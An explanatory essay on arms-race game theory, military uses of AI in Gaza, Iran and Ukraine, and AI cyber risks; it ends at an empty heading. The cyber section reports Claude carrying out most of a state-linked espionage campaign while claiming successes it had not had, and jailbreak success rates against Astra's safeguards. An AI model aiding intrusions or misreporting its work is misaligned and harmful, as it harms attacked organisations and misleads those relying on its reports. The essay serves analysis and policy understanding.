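# AI weapons, AI security risks and the game theory of arms races

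## Arms races as games: the basic ideas

An arms race is a competition in which two or more states build up their weapons in response to one another. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Many analysts now describe the competition over artificial intelligence (AI) in the same terms. Armed forces use AI to identify targets and guide weapons, and hackers use it to break into computer networks. The companies and governments that develop the most capable systems watch one another closely, and any of them may hesitate to slow down alone even if it sees danger in moving fast.

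Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to reason about that hesitation. It has been linked with weapons since at least 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the puzzle that Albert Tucker later named the prisoner's dilemma. They worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that pursued game theory because of its possible applications to nuclear strategy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

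### One decision, two states

A game in this sense consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank how good each outcome is for each player. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay, contains a simple example. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to build a new weapon. Building costs 1. A state that builds while its rival does not can take 2 from the rival, for a net gain of 1. If both build, they end in a standoff and each has spent 1. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell and B's second.

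| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by refraining. Building is better by 1 in either case, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning a player's best choice whatever the other does. B faces the same payoffs, so both build and each gets −1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A state that stopped building alone would fall from −1 to −2. Both states would prefer mutual restraint, which gives each 0, but it is not an equilibrium because either could gain 1 by building.

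This game is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a state that is certain its rival will not build still does better by building. A treaty helps only if it changes the payoffs, for instance by imposing a penalty greater than 1 on any state that builds.

Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect, here by building alone), R (the reward for joint restraint), P (the punishment when both sides defect) and S (the "sucker's" payoff for restraint when the other side defects). Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

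### Stag hunt and chicken

Small changes to the numbers can produce a different game. Suppose that an unarmed state still loses 2 to an armed rival, but that the rival gains only 0.5, because fighting ruins most of what it hoped to seize. Building alone now yields 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, less than the 0 from joint restraint. Each state therefore does best to hold back if its rival does, but still does best to build if its rival builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, though any of them can leave to chase a hare.

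The stag hunt has two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice, one where both refrain and one where both build. Both states prefer the first, and neither wants to build if the other refrains, but doubt about what the other will do can still lead them to the second. With these payoffs, a state does better by refraining only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to refrain. A state that has no idea, and treats the odds as even, will build.

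The game of chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The original numbers produce this game if two armed states are likely to blunder into a war that lowers each one's payoff by a further 3, so that joint building yields −4. The best response to a rival that builds is now to refrain and accept −2, so in each of the two stable outcomes one state builds and the other refrains. Each state would like to be the one that builds, but if both build, both get the worst result. In a third equilibrium, each state builds with a probability of one-third, so both build one time in nine.

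| Payoff to one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds alone (T) | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both refrain (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build (P) | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Refrains alone (S) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Order | T > R > P > S | R > T > P > S | T > R > S > P |
| Equilibria without randomising | Both build | Both refrain, or both build | One builds, the other refrains |

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis used the first two games to ask what makes restraint more likely, and gave most weight to S, the loss from being exploited. In the stag hunt above, if a state that refrains alone loses 1.2 instead of 2, the confidence it needs that its rival will refrain drops from two-thirds to two-sevenths. A state that can survive being cheated can also wait to see what its rival does before choosing. American officials debating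 the hydrogen bomb disagreed about whether their country could survive this. Opponents of a crash programme thought its margin of safety was wide enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while supporters expected a catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

### Playing more than once

States set weapons budgets every year, so each can respond to what the other did the year before. Suppose that two states in the original prisoner's dilemma each refrain until the other builds, and then build for ever. After each round, another follows with probability *p*. A state that builds first gains 1 at once and then gets −1 instead of 0 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.5, that number is 1, so the expected loss equals the gain. When *p* is 0.9, it is 9, so the state can expect to lose 9 in order to gain 1. Restraint holds when *p* exceeds one-half,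 or in general (T − R)/(T − P).

Robert Aumann, who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, showed more generally that "peaceful cooperation is often an equilibrium solution in a repeated game", in the words of the Nobel Prize's *Conflict and cooperation through the lens of game theory* (2005). Players can sustain cooperation with a rule less harsh than permanent retaliation. Robert Axelrod held two computer tournaments in the early 1980s in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat, a program that cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's last move, won both. But no rule is best against every opponent, and repetition makes restraint possible but not certain, because two states that build weapons in every round are also in equilibrium.

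The argument fails if both sides know which round is the last. If there are exactly ten rounds, both sides build in the tenth, because no later round remains in which restraint could be rewarded. Both can foresee this in the ninth, so restraint gains them nothing there and they build then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. In long games of fixed length, however, real people cooperate about as much as in games with no known end, except in the last few rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a sign that the proof assumes too much about what players know of each other's rationality.

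Cooperation is harder to sustain when one round can end the game. If building alone gives a state a lead that its rival can never challenge, the rival has no later round in which to retaliate. The gain is then 1 against 0, however long the game might otherwise have lasted. Retaliation also requires each side to see what the other did. Jervis recommended inspection for this reason. He also favoured breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single breach gains little and the victim can stop cooperating before losing much.

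### The security dilemma

So far we have taken the payoffs as given. Jervis's larger contribution was to ask what determines them when neither state wants to attack. He started from the security dilemma, which is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but any such navy could also threaten Germany's coasts, colonies and trade, whatever the British intended.

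Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables, the first being whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose that A spends $100 million on new forces and B can restore its safety by spending $50 million. A then needs $25 million to answer B, B needs $12.5 million to answer A, and their total spending levels off at $200 million. If it instead takes $120 million to offset each $100 million, the replies grow to $144 million and then $173 million, and the race has no natural end. An advantage for attack also makes it dangerous to wait in a crisis, since the side that strikes first may win. Leaders' beliefs about which side has the advantage matter as much as the facts. Before 1914, most European leaders thought that a fast offensive would decide the next war. They mobilised against each other in haste, then found that trenches and machine guns favoured the defence.

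The other variable is whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can buy defensive weapons without alarming its neighbours, and it gets some warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive ones. Jervis combined the two variables into four "worlds".

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **The two look alike** | Peaceful states must arm like aggressors; arms races and first strikes are likely. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma remains but is milder. Most periods of history fit here. |
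| **The two can be told apart** | Peaceful states can show what they are, but aggression may still pay. | Safest: no peaceful state has a reason to buy offensive arms. |

At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga doubted that anyone could separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. He said a weapon looked offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you faced. Jervis conceded that many cases are unclear but thought weapons could still be compared. A fixed fortress cannot be used to invade, whereas heavy mobile artillery is especially useful for destroying fortresses. He cited the Washington naval settlement of 1922 as an agreement built on this idea. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands other than Hawaii, and for some years each country found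 it harder to attack the other.

### Retaliation as a substitute for defence

Jervis placed nuclear weapons outside the worst of the four worlds, even though no state can reliably protect its cities from them. If each side has a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, an attacker can expect destruction in return, and the effect is much the same as if defence had the advantage.

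*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assigns separate payoffs to the decision to fire such weapons. If neither side fires, each gets 0. A side that fires alone gets −2, because its victim retaliates with the weapons that survive. If both fire, each gets −4, and a side that holds its fire while the other attacks gets −5. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold if the other holds and to fire if the other fires. Holding is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will also hold is above one-third. A side that expects an attack gains by firing first, because doing so reduces its loss from 5 to 4. If an attack could not weaken the retaliation, that gain would disappear, and holding would be at least as good as firing whatever the rival did. The safety of each side's retaliatory force therefore matters more than the number of weapons.

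Submarines come closest to that condition. They are hard to find, and their missiles are not used to destroy other submarines, so neither side has a military reason to build more when the other does. Land-based missiles with several accurate warheads are more dangerous, because they can destroy the enemy's missiles on the ground as well as retaliate. By the same logic, a missile shield over a state's own cities threatens the other side, because it would let the shielded state attack without fear of retaliation. This concern was one reason the two superpowers limited anti-missile systems in a 1972 treaty.

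Critics of this view replied that a lead in warheads might still make a state look resolute, and that a state could fight a nuclear war in small, controlled steps that a second-strike capability alone could not counter. Jervis thought that both objections depended largely on what leaders believed, and that the United States could weaken those beliefs by refusing to talk as if they were true. This is plausible for the first objection but less convincing for the second, since a rival that expects a limited war to stay limited may ignore what the United States says.

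### Schelling on enemies who bargain

Thomas Schelling, the economist who shared the 2005 prize with Aumann, argued that mutual deterrence gives enemies something to cooperate about. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, compared two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. He wanted arms control to make such forces more secure, less prone to accident and under less pressure to fire quickly, even if the number of weapons did not fall. On this reasoning, weapons that could devastate cities but could not reach the enemy's missiles had an advantage, because they gave neither side a temptation to strike first. He and Morton Halperin wrote that arms control should make war less likely, make it less destructive if it came, and cut the cost of preparing for it.

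Schelling was equally interested in threats. A threat is credible if the state that makes it would still want to carry it out when the time came. "If you build, I will build too" is credible in the prisoner's dilemma above, because once the rival has built, building yields −1 and refraining −2. It is not credible in chicken, where building in response would yield −4. Schelling saw that a player can make such a threat credible by limiting its own options. If a government visibly and irrevocably commits itself to building in response, a rival that builds gets −4 instead of 1. Reinhard Selten later put the idea into mathematical form. The danger is that if both governments bind themselves to build, both get −4.

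West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and American forces could not hold it by conventional means. A threat to begin an all-out nuclear war over it was hard to believe. In a memorandum that President Kennedy read in July 1961, Schelling proposed that any nuclear weapons should be used mainly to raise the risk of general war for both sides until the Soviet leaders gave way, and only incidentally to destroy targets. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, objected that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six and the first then twelve, until one of them decided it was better to strike first with everything.

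Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, finds a contradiction in Schelling's thinking that his admirers have often overlooked. Arms control was meant to remove uncertainty about attack, while coercion worked by creating it. Both ideas shaped American policy, the first through the treaties of the 1970s and the second through the graduated bombing of North Vietnam, which Gavin counts among the worst operations in American military history. Schelling's reasoning about commitment is sound as game theory, but his Berlin plan also required Soviet leaders, in the middle of a crisis, to recognise a nuclear explosion as a message and interpret it as its senders intended.

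### Where the payoffs come from

A model can show what follows from a set of payoffs. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two states that pursue the game's payoffs will both build weapons, and we can deduce this without studying their leaders. Checking that the payoffs are right takes evidence about what governments value, what they believe about each other and what the weapons can do. Any errors in the payoffs carry over into the model's conclusions. Gavin argues that Schelling and his contemporaries often made this kind of error because they drew their ideas of surprise attack and arms racing from a simplistic reading of history.

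Jervis found a small example in a British memorandum of 1903. W. G. Nicholson advised on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. He set out the outcomes much as a game theorist would. If Britain alone built, it gained a considerable defensive advantage; if Russia alone built, Britain was much worse off; if both built, the advantages cancelled out and the money had been spent. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis noticed that Nicholson had left out the case in which neither side built. The payoff in that case is R, and the game is a stag hunt if R is above T and a prisoner's dilemma if R is below T. From Nicholson's list, the Committee of Imperial Defence could not tell whether an understanding with Russia was worth seeking.

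## How armed forces use AI in war

Armed forces now use AI at every step of an attack, although the evidence is much better for some steps than for others. Officers call these steps the kill chain: finding a possible target, identifying it, deciding whether and how to attack it, and guiding a weapon to it.

### From detection to strike

The first step produces more information than people can examine. When the Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, its analysts were searching drone footage frame by frame for objects that might be visible only for a moment, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Image-recognition software learns from many labelled pictures of tanks, launchers and other objects, then marks whatever resembles them in new footage.

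Other software combines these detections with satellite imagery and reports on enemy troops, then proposes and ranks targets. A planning tool compares the aircraft and weapons within reach and gives a commander several ways to carry out the strike. If the radio link fails in the last stretch of flight, a camera and a small onboard computer can keep a drone pointed at its target. Software can also divide the work among many drones, so one operator can direct several at once.

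A decision-support system proposes targets or plans to a person, who then decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to A News, the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The distinction has little to do with how advanced the software is. Some warships have long carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, without using any modern AI. A language model that drafts a list for an officer to approve is only decision support, however sophisticated it is.

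### Target lists in Gaza

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli military used two decision-support systems to speed up targeting. The Gospel recommended buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender rated individual Palestinians by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The military has publicly acknowledged the Gospel and credited it with producing targets quickly.

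Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from one investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers and published his findings in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. The officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, that it did not use AI to identify militants, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The last point and the officer's account could both be true, since a rule requiring an examination does not determine how long officers spend on it.

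### Maven in the war with Iran

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the 2017 programme. The software company Palantir now supplies it. By September 2026 it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. These totals fit a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which put the American pace at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

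Maven at that time included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, but accounts of what Claude did differ. According to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), two people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude had together proposed hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Outlook Business' *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed Iran* cites the Wall Street Journal, whose sources said that Central Command, the regional headquarters, had used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. These may be different descriptions of the same work. All three accounts rest on unnamed sources, Anthropic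 and Palantir declined to comment, and nobody has confirmed what Claude contributed to any particular strike.

American forces probably used other language models besides Claude in the attacks. In June, a senior Pentagon official said they had also used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products hours before the bombing began, after a dispute over the company's limits on their use. The armed forces kept using Claude while they looked for substitutes, and by September they expected to move all classified work to other models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

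A state's adversaries can use the same commercial AI models that its own forces rely on. Anthropic disclosed that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

### Drones in Ukraine

Jamming has led Ukraine to put AI in the weapons themselves. A pilot usually steers an attack drone by watching video from its camera, but Russian jammers can cut the video, the control link and satellite navigation. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have a function called target lock. The operator marks a target on the screen, and software then tracks it and corrects the drone's course, so the drone can continue to the target if the link fails. In HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an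 analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that people are still significantly involved in all the systems in use, especially in choosing the target.

A drone that flies on to a target its operator chose is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. The Hornet, a Ukrainian strike drone, is harder to classify. Zhluktenko described it as using target lock. But in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Teslova (2026) reports that Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence intelligence company Janes, said Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they found them. The Hornet is an autonomous weapon if nobody approves the vehicle it picks, but not if an operator marks each vehicle over the drone's satellite link. The same drone could be used either way,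 and a video of the explosion would not show which way its crew had used it.

Russia and Ukraine have quickly expanded their use of AI drones. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that neither side was yet fielding them at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported that both sides were using them by October 2026, and that President Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year. On 2 December, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, but it is unconfirmed whether any of the drones used against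 Kyiv did so.

AI has spread more slowly to ground robots and to the coordination of whole forces. A Ukrainian brigade tested AI navigation for a ground robot on a combat mission, which Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) presents as a world first. Navigation is a much narrower task than choosing a target. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre at Ukraine's defence ministry, expects AI systems to merge into a single network overseeing the battlefield and predicts a "war of operating systems" with Russia in three to five years, according to Military Times' *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*.

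Some Ukrainians think the importance of AI in these weapons is exaggerated. One specialist, Goncharuk, told Euromaidan Press that fibre-optic cables, which protect the pilot's signals from jamming, had worked far better than AI targeting, which often failed in unusual situations. But by late 2025 engineers were developing ways to disrupt the cables, according to War Room (2025), a journal of the US Army War College. If they succeed, the case for autonomous guidance will be stronger.

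### The military case

Commanders want AI partly for speed. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that in exercises, Maven cut the time needed to deliver targeting information from 12 hours to under a minute, and 20 soldiers did work that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war. These figures don't show how many of the targets were correct.

Ukraine also uses robots and drones because it has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to expose fewer of them to fire. Zelenskyy said ground robots had supported more than 20,000 missions in three months of 2026, including supply runs and medical evacuations, AP reported. He also announced that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry or Ukrainian casualties, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Most of these machines still depend on human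 operators, so they protect soldiers largely through remote control. AI adds to that protection by keeping the machines working when the link to the operator fails.

Resistance to jamming is the most persuasive of these arguments, and it makes restraint difficult. An army that gives up autonomous guidance while its enemy keeps it will lose drones to jamming that the enemy's drones would survive. In the previous section's notation, this lowers S, the payoff for refraining alone. Russia and Ukraine both face the same loss.

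Faster targeting may not win wars. In July, the head of Central Command told the Pentagon and the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran, according to an Axios report cited by O'Connor. But Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

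### The Red Cross's objections

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Each duty requires a judgement about a particular attack at a particular time and place. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these laws and assists victims of war, warns that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes the duties hard to meet. For example, a depot may hold only army lorries when a commander launches a drone, but a civilian ambulance may be there by the time the drone arrives. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting sensors and software replace human decisions about life and death.

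The UN human rights office also asks who would be accountable for an unlawful killing, and fears that armed groups and criminals will obtain such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two allied organisations warn of algorithmic bias, meaning systematic errors that affect some groups of people more than others. Governments disagree about whether existing law is adequate, and more than a decade of talks has not produced a treaty on these weapons.

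The ICRC's legal argument is strongest for a weapon that searches a wide area for a long time. It is weaker for target lock, because a person has chosen the target shortly before impact. The systems reportedly used in Gaza and Iran don't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, because an officer approves the targets they propose. How much that approval protects civilians depends on how many of the proposals are wrong and whether the officer can spot the errors.

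### How a fairly accurate system can be mostly wrong

Suppose an army uses software to look for combatants in a population of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are combatants. The software flags 90% of the combatants and 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Combatants** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Civilians** | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| **Total** | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

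Only 900 of the 5,850 people flagged, about 15%, are combatants. Civilians outnumber combatants by 99 to 1, so flagging 5% of civilians produces more names than flagging 90% of combatants. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the software could flag no more than 100 civilians, or about 0.1% of them.

The same software's flags are right much more often if the army uses it only on people there is already reason to suspect. In a group of 2,000 suspects, half of them combatants, it would flag 900 combatants and 50 civilians, so 95% of the flags would be right. An accuracy figure therefore means little without a description of the people it covers.

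The best-known figure for Lavender comes from Abraham's sources, who said that a check of a sample had found the system right about 90% of the time. Republic World describes this as a 10% false-positive rate, but that term refers to the share of civilians whom a system flags. Gaza had more than two million inhabitants, so flagging 10% of its civilians would have produced about 200,000 names, far more than the 37,000 that Abraham reported. The 10% makes sense only as the share of the list that was wrong, which would be about 3,700 people.

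AI also makes mistakes when recognising objects in images. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure was less than 30%. The software may have improved since then.

### What human review can correct

Suppose an analyst reviews all 5,850 flags, removes 80% of the civilians and mistakenly removes 10% of the combatants. The list now contains 810 combatants and 990 civilians, so more than half the people on it are still civilians. A second, equally good analyst with separate evidence would reduce it to 729 combatants and 198 civilians, making it 79% combatants. But if the second analyst has only the same file as the first, both are likely to make the same mistakes, and the second review may change very little.

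Review also takes time. One person spending 20 seconds on each flag could review the original list in 32.5 hours, but at half an hour per flag the work would take 2,925 hours, or about 73 working weeks. An army that adopts AI to strike 1,000 targets in a day has a strong incentive to choose the shorter review.

On the first day of the Iran war, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its inquiry. The fullest account is Bloomberg's, which draws on more than two dozen current and former officials and is summarised in Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main targeting database still listed it as military. In 2019 an analyst had noted changes at the site,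 but in a separate system. Maven processed the outdated entry along with many others, and the site ended up as a recommended target. Checking the recommendation against the same database would not have revealed the error.

Other evidence could have exposed the mistake. The New York Times found that satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The military's targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but three sources told CNN that officials had ignored them for the sake of "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Michigan Public (2026) explains that specialist teams help commanders draw up "no strike" lists that include schools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90%. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist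 in civilian harm reviewed the site.

It is still unclear how far AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was probably human and not the result of new technology. People involved in the inquiry later told Bloomberg that some staff had trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. These accounts are compatible, because people supplied the bad data and staff who trusted the software had less reason to question it. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

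A reviewer can correct an error like this one if they have independent evidence, enough time to study it and the authority to stop the attack. Without the evidence, even a conscientious reviewer cannot correct it. An operator also cannot correct a drone that has lost its communications link, even if a civilian walks into its path. Larry Lewis, a former American government adviser on civilian harm, argues that the biggest risk is failing to check the results afterwards, because an army that does not assess its strikes cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

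### What the United States and China spend

Official budgets give only a rough idea of spending on these systems. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones. The total covers some remotely piloted vehicles and leaves out AI in many other programmes. The Pentagon has also awarded Anthropic, Google and other developers contracts worth up to $200 million, according to Outlook Business.

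China announced a defence budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $245 billion) for 2025, but it does not publish a figure for military AI. In 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from Chinese military purchasing records that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The American and Chinese figures differ in date and in what they count, so they cannot show which country spends more. Chinese planners can read much of the American budget request line by line, while American planners have to infer China's spending from purchase notices. If American planners overestimate that spending, they have a reason to ask Congress for more money.

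## How AI creates security risks beyond the battlefield

Much of the danger from AI arises outside the military uses that defence budgets cover. Criminals and foreign intelligence services can misuse a company's model, and outsiders can steal it or tamper with it. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, can also take actions nobody asked for. A state deciding whether to hold back in an arms race has to consider these risks, because a rival might benefit from such an incident or be blamed for it.

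### Simulated attacks on company networks

The best public measurements of AI's hacking skill come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. AISI builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and records how far a model gets without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from surveying its network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates the attack would take people 20 hours.

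In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished the test in six of ten attempts.

AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the figure was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The latest values are very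 uncertain, because only six of the test tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

The Last Ones has no defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. AISI had expected no public model to solve it in 2026. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two had solved it in every completed run.

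| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and the network lacked the cloud services that most organisations use. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though it didn't give them any passwords.

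AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That reasonably describes the models' skill, since better tools or a bigger budget could improve the results, but it does not apply to networks that people are actively defending. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. However, he thought the newest models could probably break into some British organisations unaided.

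### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI had already concluded from its own tests that GPT-6 Astra was dangerous in the wrong hands. The company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for handling dangerous capabilities, rates a model's cyber skill as Critical if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

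On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, it gave Astra the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had done so for any of its models. Its evidence included expert-led tests in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them.

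Irregular, an outside evaluator, was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) agrees that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but records no successful attack on a fully hardened target. "Hardened" has no agreed meaning, so OpenAI and Irregular may have used it for targets of different difficulty. OpenAI has a commercial interest in presenting its model as powerful, but the rating also had a commercial downside, since the company delayed parts of Astra's release and restricted access to its most advanced cyber functions.

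The safeguards on the public version are imperfect. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate software to screen for abuse and sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky.

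### Attacks by people who use AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which broke into a small number of its targets. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude also reported successes it had not had, so the operators had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had released too little technical detail for others to check its account.

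A year later, such attacks seem to have become common. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Many use software that connects an AI model to ordinary hacking tools, so the model can plan steps, check the results and try again. In October and November, attacks that officials linked to AI disrupted the European Commission and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. Canada found intruders in the system it uses to issue export permits.

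According to the NCSC, the recent attacks exploited old weaknesses and involved nothing that ordinary hackers couldn't do. But they were faster, more persistent and cheaper. Most of the harm seen so far therefore has little to do with Astra's original research in Zero Energy. An organisation that had fixed its known weaknesses would have been much safer from these attacks, but it might still be vulnerable to Astra.

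### Which side gains

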